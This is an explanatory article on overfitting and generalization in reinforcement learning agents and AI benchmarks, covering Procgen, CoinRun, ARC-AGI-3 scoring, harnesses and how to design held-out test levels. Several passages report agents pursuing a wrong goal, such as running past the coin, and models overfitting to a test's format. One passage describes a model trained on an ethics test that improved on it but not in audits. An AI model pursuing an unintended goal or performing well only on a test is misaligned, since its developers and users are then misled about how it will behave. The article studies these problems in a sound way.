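*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports both kinds of overfitting in simple versions of arcade games. In the one based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the player must fetch a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. The game has five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4, and the researchers wrote a generator to make more. The table shows average scores after 60 million training steps.

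| Trained on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | New generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| No training (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

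Agents trained only on level 0 scored close to the maximum on it but worse than random on three of the other four human-designed levels. Agents trained on four levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, which is better than random but far below their scores on the training levels.

Agents trained on generated levels saw a new level in every episode, so they could not memorize layouts. They earned about half the maximum score on new generated levels, but on level 4 they did worse than random and worse than agents trained on four human-designed levels. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the generator's distribution of levels instead of to particular levels.

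The effect varied between games. In one based on *Frogger*, the best agents won 57% of difficult generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. One of those five puts a river in the player's starting row, which the generator never does, but the researchers could not fully explain the failures on the other four. In *Solarfox*, agents trained on generated levels did about as well on human-designed ones.

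### How many levels it takes to prevent memorization

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right. Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. The agents that performed best trained on a new level in every episode, about 2 million levels in all.

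The Procgen experiments extended this to 16 games, including CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on a set of between 100 and 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

Rough arithmetic suggests why agents overfit when they train on few levels. In 200 million steps, an agent can play a million episodes of 200 steps each. With 100 training levels, it plays each one about 10,000 times, which is enough practice to learn a separate route through each. With 100,000 levels, it plays each one about ten times, so it gains more from skills that work on many levels.

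Adding levels is one of several ways to reduce overfitting. In the 2018 experiments, Cobbe and colleagues kept the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and tried other methods, such as covering random parts of the image. Making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped most, perhaps because random moves take the agent off a memorized route, so it has to find its way from somewhere new. Larger networks also did better on unseen levels in both sets of experiments, even though they have more capacity to memorize.

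### A fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as they roughly do in many older Atari games. Every training episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved through the sequence until it failed a level, which ended the episode. In principle an episode could go on indefinitely, but agents rarely got beyond the 20th level in any game.

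In most games, training scores rose as the agents learned to get through the first several levels. When the researchers chose the sequence of levels at random and kept everything else the same, scores collapsed. They concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general, although the training scores had made it look as if they were learning to play.

The arrangement strongly encourages memorization. An agent that never gets past level 20 has seen at most 20 levels, and it has played the first one in every episode. It can therefore earn more reward by perfecting its route through the early levels than by learning general skills.

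Counting the levels an agent passes before its first failure also makes the gap look larger than comparing pass rates would. If an agent passes each level with probability p, it passes p ÷ (1 − p) levels on average before failing. That is 19 levels at a pass rate of 95% and 4 at 80%. A developer who runs a similar test should therefore also record the agent's pass rate on individual new levels.

### Why more training levels can raise the training score

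In many Procgen games, an agent's training score rose as the training set grew past a certain size, even though having more levels to memorize would be expected to lower it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum. A large random set contains levels of many difficulties, and an agent that learns a general skill on the easy ones, instead of memorizing them, can use that skill on harder ones that it would otherwise have failed.

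In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2024) found direct evidence of such a curriculum. They rewrote Procgen to control settings such as the number of platforms in a level. In the game Ninja, agents mastered levels with few platforms and small gaps early in training and the hardest levels only near the end, although the mixture of levels never changed.

Agents sometimes need intermediate levels to make this progress. In Leaper, the agent has to cross roads and rivers, and the original game always has equal numbers of road and river lanes, from zero to three of each. After 25 million steps, agents were still not learning mainly from the hardest levels. When Tan and colleagues added six unequal combinations, learning began to shift towards the hardest levels after about 2 million steps. In CoinRun, removing one group of settings stopped progress, while removing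 another improved the overall score.

The results support the idea of an implicit curriculum, but they don't show how it depends on the size of the training set, because those agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels.

### The gap in newer experiments

Most experiments so far used small networks trained from scratch, and later agents do better. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, used a larger network and gave it several consecutive frames at once. These changes cut the average shortfall against the Procgen target score from 0.58 to 0.36.

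Standard methods still overfit in 2026. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents performed stably in training but scored much lower when the researchers changed physical properties such as friction or gravity. Those changes were outside the training range, so the drop may not come from memorization.

The generalization gap can also be misleading without a random agent's score for comparison. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games. The gaps for two of the games, Miner and Heist, were almost identical.

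| Game | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Random agent on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |

The Miner agents learned a good deal that carried over to new levels. The Heist agents passed about 29% of new levels, compared with 32% for random play, so there is no sign that anything carried over. Heist agents that trained for three times as many steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, scored 6.94 on their training levels but only 3.00 on new ones.

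The score also depends on how the agent picks its actions during the test. A test program can either draw each action at random from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. On new levels, the Miner agents scored 5.93 when actions were drawn from the probabilities and 0.60 when the most likely action was always taken, which is worse than an agent that acts at random. Always taking the most likely action can leave an agent repeating a move that makes no progress. Keshari recommends that researchers state which method they used and report the random agent's score on both sets of levels.

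### The coin at the end of the level

Training on more levels prevents memorization, but an agent can still learn a rule that holds only within the generator's range. The best-known example again comes from CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), agents trained on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin at random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

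The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward was specified correctly, because the agents earned it only by collecting the coin.

Testing on new levels from the original generator could not have exposed the problem. The coin is at the right-hand end of every level that generator produces, so an agent that follows the rule "go to the coin" earns the same reward as one that follows "go to the right-hand end". Moving the coin shows which rule an agent follows, because only the first rule still leads to it.

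Even then, the score should be compared with a baseline, because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it on 55.50%. The small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving past it. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, measuring how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see.

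In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agents go for it far more often in the test, and a larger share helped further. Running to the end of those levels often earned nothing, so the agents got more reward if they learned to recognize the coin.

Small variations in position helped less. In a maze game where the agent looks for cheese, the researchers kept the cheese in the top right corner during training, and agents learned to go to that corner. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner helped only gradually, and agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The rule "go to the top right" is still nearly correct when the cheese is always close to that corner. A few levels that clearly contradict the rule may therefore help more than many that depart from it slightly.

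### Which rule an agent learns

Running right and going to the wall beside the coin both fit the CoinRun training levels, so the agents might have learned either rule. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agents reached the wall, they went through it and kept moving right. The value function had learned something different. Its predictions of reward were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

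Sometimes the training levels give agents no basis for choosing between rules. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Developers therefore can't assume that agents will always prefer one kind of feature.

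Most of these agents trained on one object and then on another. The first object still influenced their choices after the second stage, even when the two objects had nothing in common. If the objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents relied on that feature more and learned less about what was new. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent went for. After retraining an agent to correct a wrong goal, a developer should therefore check whether the old goal still affects its behaviour.

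Training levels can also be too limited in ways other than layout, such as episode length. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields give protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

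The problem also affects large networks. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten arithmetic examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Gopher is an old model, but the cause is the same as in CoinRun. All the examples fitted both the intended rule and the simpler rule of asking a question before answering.

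### Choosing levels that separate the goals

A developer who knows about the coin can move it in some of the training levels. If nobody has noticed the problem, a program that selects levels by regret may still find the useful ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), using mazes where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner.

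Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training seldom finds the best policy, so a shortfall this small could easily remain. The researchers proved that a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still be this close to the best average score. But the mouse's regret is high on a level where it misses the cheese, so a program that selects for high regret will keep choosing that level. The researchers also proved that an agent whose highest regret is close to the minimum will score close to the best possible on any mixture of levels, provided it can see the whole level.

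The share of training levels that separated the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10% across the experiments. With domain randomization, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the three environments and 1% in the third. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The best version of ACCEL, which calculated the highest achievable score exactly, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

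Results were worse when the program had to estimate the best score. In a game with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Agents rarely scored well by chance on the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated the best possible score there. Selection by positive value loss or by p(1 − p) could also miss such levels, because both tend to give low priority to levels the agent never passes.

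When the generator always put the cheese in the same place, ACCEL kept agents from learning the wrong goal only if its edits could move the cheese. A developer therefore has to let the cheese's position vary, but doesn't have to know in advance that agents will rely on that position.

A broad generator can sometimes prepare agents for levels that people design. In *Kinetix* (2024), agents trained on random physics levels solved most of the small hand-designed levels they had never seen and some of the medium-sized ones. They improved only slowly on the large ones, partly because more of the large random levels seemed unsolvable.

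### What a test on new levels measures

Testing an agent on new levels from its training generator measures how well it performs across the range of levels that generator produces. Developers need this score if they will use the agent only within that range. The test takes little extra work because the generator already exists.

Testing on new levels also helps explain other failures. If an agent scores well in training but misses the coin after the developer moves it, the developer can't tell without this test whether the agent learned the wrong rule or simply memorized its training levels. The table shows how the results relate.

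| Training levels | New levels from the same generator | Levels outside its range | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The agent memorized its training levels |
| High | High | Low | The agent learned a rule that holds only within the generator's range, or it lacks a skill that training never required |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent has not learned the task, even though the gap is small |

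In the first case, the developer can add training levels from the same generator. In the second, adding more of those levels won't help, so the developer has to change the generator.

The test works only if the levels are new to the agent. The key, door and lava generator can produce 35,672 levels. If all are equally likely, an agent that trains on a random one in each of a million episodes will see each level about 28 times, and will almost certainly see them all. The developer should therefore set some levels aside before training begins. Excluding them by layout is safer than excluding them by seed, because two seeds can produce the same level.

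## Test levels that training has not covered

Test levels can differ from an agent's training levels by a little or a lot. An agent may pass new layouts but fail on a larger grid, and a single score on "unfamiliar levels" would not show this. It therefore helps to prepare several sets of test levels, each less like the training levels than the last. The table shows five such sets for an agent trained on the nine-by-nine key, door and lava levels.

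| Test levels | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same levels | Layouts from training | The agent learned something that works on those layouts, possibly only a route |
| New seeds | Layouts from the same generator that the developer kept out of training | The agent doesn't depend on memorized layouts |
| New parameter ranges | A grid of 15 by 15 tiles, or a goal outside its usual corner | What the agent learned holds beyond the values it practised on |
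| New combinations | A strip of lava in front of the key, so that the agent must cross lava before it can open the door | The agent can use known skills in an order it has never practised |
| New mechanics | Ice on which the agent slides until it hits something | The agent can work out a new rule during the test, or its old habits happen to work |

This order reflects how far the developer thinks each set is from the training levels, but the sets' difficulty for the agent may not follow it. An agent that copes with a larger grid may still fail when the walls change colour. Running all five sets is therefore better than running only the one expected to be hardest. Each set should also change only one thing, so the new combinations should stay on the nine-by-nine grid.

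An agent's policy stays fixed during a test, so the agent can handle a new mechanic only by remembering what happened earlier and acting on it. A network that sees only the current picture can't do this, however long it trained. The level must also give the agent a fair chance to learn the new rule. If the first contact with an unknown tile ends the episode, a failure shows only that the agent didn't guess what the tile did.

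With language models, even the developer may not know how much a level differs from the training data. Sliding ice would be new to the agent in the table, but a language model's training data probably describes dozens of games that use it. To be sure a mechanic is new to such a model, somebody has to invent it and keep it secret. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games released in March 2026, is an attempt to do this on a large scale.

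### How ARC-AGI-3 teaches a new game

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests for AI, describes 135 environments, each a small game with its own rules. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The game waits for each action, so thinking slowly doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage.

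Each environment has at least six levels, always in the same order. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial where the agent can find out what its actions do. Later levels require it to combine what it learned on earlier ones. A single environment therefore tests the agent on both new mechanics and new combinations of them. Procgen agents could memorize a fixed sequence of levels because they replayed it throughout training, but an ARC-AGI-3 agent should be seeing each sequence for the first time.

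The designers reject any environment with a single mechanic that only grows larger or harder, whereas each bsuite test raises a single difficulty. A failure in ARC-AGI-3 is therefore harder to explain, but the earlier levels help narrow down the cause. If an agent fails level 4 after passing level 3 in few moves, it probably understood the rules up to that point, and the developer can start with whatever level 4 added.

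The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". They assume only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things can fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The key, door and lava level wouldn't qualify, because a language model already knows what keys are for.

ARC Prize also checks whether two environments are really different. It looks for one program that solves both and compares its length with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the shared program is at least 50% shorter, the environments are probably too similar. For example, if each separate solution has 200 lines, a shared program of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that the environments are too similar. This method should catch pairs like the lending library and the tool-rental shop described earlier.

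### Random agents and human players

A random agent plays every environment before release. It must not pass any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial in a longer run of a million steps. Another program maps the positions a player can reach, treats different routes to the same position as one, and calculates how likely random play is to win. ARC Prize's limit is one win in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels can be easier. Random play wins the first level of one public environment once in 355 attempts.

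These checks rule out luck but not a systematic search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58% on hidden games, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, both leading entries explored as many actions as possible, looking for a winning combination. An agent can evidently pass some levels this way without understanding the game, which is one reason to count its actions as well as the levels it passes.

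Ten members of the public also tried each environment. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. When several people got stuck at the same level, the designers watched recordings to find out whether a rule was unclear. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. The tests show that each game has a solution a person can find without instructions, but not that a typical person will find it. OpenAI estimated from the play records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

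### How the scoring works

An agent earns a score for each level it completes, based on how many actions it took:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level the first time they played the game. If that is 10 actions, an agent scores 100% if it also takes 10 actions and 25% if it takes 20. To save money, the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human figure, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is 4%.

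An agent can score above 100% on a level if it needs fewer actions than people do. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps a level's score at 115% in its text, but its formula squares 1.15, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation sets the maximum at 1.15, so 115% is the figure to use.

Each environment's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The overall score is the unweighted average across environments. The table shows an agent that matches people on the first three of five levels and fails the rest.

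| Level | Weight | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | **6** |

The agent scores 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. Playing the first three levels faster wouldn't have raised its score, because another rule caps the environment's score at the weighted share of levels completed. In an environment with six levels, the same performance would earn 6 ÷ 21, or 29%.

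An agent that completes all five levels but takes 16 actions wherever people take 10 would get almost the same overall score, with 39% on every level and 39% overall. This agent worked out the whole game but played it inefficiently, while the other played well until something on level 4 stopped it. They need different fixes, and only the level scores show which problem an agent has. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25%, less than the one that got stuck, although a developer who needs the job finished would prefer the agent that finished.

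The zero on level 5 is also weaker evidence than the zero on level 4. The agent plays the levels in order, so it never reached level 5 and might have managed whatever was new in it.

The scoring rules have already changed once. On April 14, the human figure became the median instead of the second-best result, and the cap on a level's score rose from 1.0 to 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early guess could decide the second-best result, and that a player who beat the human figure on all levels but one still couldn't reach 100%. If the second-best person took 8 actions and the median person 12, an agent that took 12 would have scored 44% before the change and 100% after it. Anyone who publishes scores should therefore keep the action counts, so that others can recalculate old results under new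 rules.

### Public games, private games and two kinds of overfitting

Of the 135 environments, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private" because ARC Prize sends them to companies' servers to test commercial models. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a prize competition. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with still pictures instead of games, had about ten public tasks for each private one.

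ARC Prize wanted to test agents on unfamiliar mechanics, so it gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. If both sets came from the same mixture of mechanics, a good score on the private games would correspond to passing new seeds, the second step in the table at the start of this section.

It distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting happens when developers train an agent on the public games, or build its harness after studying them, and then test it on those same games. To show that such a score means little, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.

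Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent domain-specific overfitting, which is preparation for the test's format in general. A developer can have a model invent many tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a verifier and train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After enough rounds, the training set may contain something similar to nearly every private task. The private tasks have then moved towards the near end of the table, although nobody has leaked them.

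ARC Prize believes this happened to its two earlier tests, whether or not the developers intended it. Its published evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct ARC code numbers for colours although the prompt never explained the code or named the test. This strongly suggests that ARC tasks were in the model's training data. It isn't evidence of generated imitations, because the model could have learned the code from the public tasks, the first of which have been available since 2019.

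Training on imitations is a reasonable way to make an agent good at such puzzles, but it becomes a problem when people treat the score as evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar tasks in general.

### What a harness built for three games did on others

ARC Prize also tested how well specially designed harnesses carry over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three public games, then ran those harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its record of past moves instead of rereading a long series of 64-by-64 grids.

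Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls, which were the same without the harness. Its earlier zero on TR87 must therefore have had another cause, probably poor use of its own history. The results on BP35 don't support the same conclusion, because nothing the researchers tried got the model through it.

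Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders could see, so the harness carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. These results support a weaker claim than ARC Prize's conclusion that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. A developer who had tried the harness on only one of the two games would have reached the wrong conclusion.

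Scores on the public games later rose much higher. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (July 2026), describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what it has seen and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33% with ARC Prize's. The games and the model were the same, so the harness must explain most of the difference, though Zeng and colleagues also reran the games with weaker scores using more reasoning and kept the better score.

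At that time, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78%. The gap between 95% and 7.78% is weak evidence of how well the new harness generalizes, because both the games and the harness changed. Measuring that would have required running the new harness on the private games. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prizewinner in the 2026 competition reported that tests on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

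### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 did no better, at 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, and since September ARC Prize has reported them under two conditions. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

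The table's standard-harness scores for the three newest models come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results by Faisal (2026). The other scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
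| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The models rank differently depending on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead on the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but all four models are then within three points of each other.

It also makes progress easy to misread. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% mixes a change of model with a change of harness. On the standard harness, the score rose by 55 points between the two models, and the adapter added another 37. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly criticized how people used the 99.9% figure.

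### Why the two harnesses give different scores

OpenAI had looked into the low scores before GPT-6 came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

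ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special features keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. Later levels depend on rules the agent discovered on earlier ones. With the standard harness, an agent can fail level 4 because it never understood the rule or because it understood the rule but didn't write it down. The adapter prevents most failures of the second kind.

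GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% therefore shows that it can work out these games and plan in them, and most of the 30 points it loses on the standard harness must come from failing to keep track of what it has learned. The adapter contains no advice about puzzles, so it doesn't raise the score the way a harness built around particular games can. The adapter score is more useful to a developer who will run the model with its usual memory features, and the standard score to one whose system makes the model rely on its own notes.

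GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning off. On the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the lowest, but 35.2% with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off may have beaten the lowest setting because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

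### Does 100% mean that models can learn any new game?

GPT-6 Astra seems to have worked out each game as it played, rather than trying everything. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. During play it wrote down objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own. In one game it listed which control moved which part of a mechanism, and the order in which to use the controls.

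The result doesn't rule out practice on imitations, because a model trained on thousands of similar games would also take good notes and waste few moves. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful, but they share the grid, the colours, the controls and the sequence of levels that starts with a tutorial. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalization, but not as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have deterministic rules and goals fixed in advance, unlike much of the real world.

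To find out how far a skill extends, a developer needs a test in a different format from the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) gives an example from outside games, based on experiments at Anthropic with older Claude models. A model trained directly on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas did better on that test but not in separate audits of its behaviour. Without the audits, the training would have looked like a success. Training a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the same test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma itself.

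A comparable check for an agent that plays grid games might use the same mechanics in a text adventure or a three-dimensional room. If the agent does much worse there, part of its grid score came from familiarity with the format. The developer should first make sure that the agent can read the new format and use the new controls, for the same reasons as with language models in the Animal-AI arena.

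### Dividing levels into sets

Holding back random seeds gives the developer only new layouts from the same generator. For the test sets that differ more from the training levels, the developer has to leave something out of the training generator, such as grids above a certain size or every level where lava lies in front of the key. Avalon's combined tasks were this kind of test for the agents that trained only on its basic tasks.

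It's also worth having two collections of unseen levels at each distance, one for everyday decisions and one for the final score. Developers who use the same levels for both will tend to pick a version that got lucky and report a score that is too high. Suppose they compare 20 versions of an agent on 50 levels, and every version has a 50% chance of passing each level. The best of the 20 will typically pass about 63%, but on a fresh set of 50 levels, that version will pass about 50%. The everyday levels may still have helped to find faults, but the developer shouldn't report the 63% as the final score.

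### When to retire a test level

A test level gradually becomes less useful as developers base decisions on its results, even if no agent trains on it. Levels that every agent passes still show whether a new version has lost a skill, but they can no longer distinguish good agents from better ones. ARC-AGI-3 has reached that point for the strongest models when they use the adapter. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

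In its testing policy, ARC Prize bars companies from keeping any data from a test, but accepts that some semi-private tasks may leak over time because they pass through outside servers. Its main remedy is to release a new version of the test about once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have become too familiar.

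That gap is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better, but one model isn't enough to settle the question. Once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the gap will be small whether or not anything has leaked. Before using such a comparison, a developer should measure the difficulty of both sets with people or with agents that can't have seen either.

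### What to report with a score

A pass rate on "held-out levels" means little unless the reader knows what the developer held out. The report should state whether the levels contained new seeds, ranges, combinations or mechanics, and how much of them the agent's developers had seen. It should also describe any training on similar generated levels and, for a language model, name the harness and the reasoning setting, since either can change the score by tens of points.

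The report should also give the results for each type of level and the number of runs. ARC Prize reports a single run, so its scores don't show how much a model's results would vary between runs. Repeating a test can be expensive, though. One run of GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, at the highest reasoning setting, cost about $26,000.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check that a private level has a solution, requires the skill its designers intended, or differs from the public levels as much as the designers believe. Readers could spot the mismatch between the text and the formula in the ARC-AGI-3 paper because the paper is public. A similar mistake in the rules of a private game could go unnoticed for much longer.

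To make up for this, ARC Prize publishes its testing code, recordings of models playing the public games, and the names of its donors, which include AI companies. A panel of three outside academics reviews its methods and security, but not each result. Others can therefore check the procedure, but they have to take the content of the private games on trust. A related problem is that entrants to its competition can't practise on anything known to resemble the test.

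To let outsiders check secret levels, a smaller developer can show a random sample to a few researchers who agree not to train on them. When the developer retires the levels, it can publish all of them with recordings of the agents' attempts. Others can then look for unsolvable levels and shortcuts, and recalculate the old scores.
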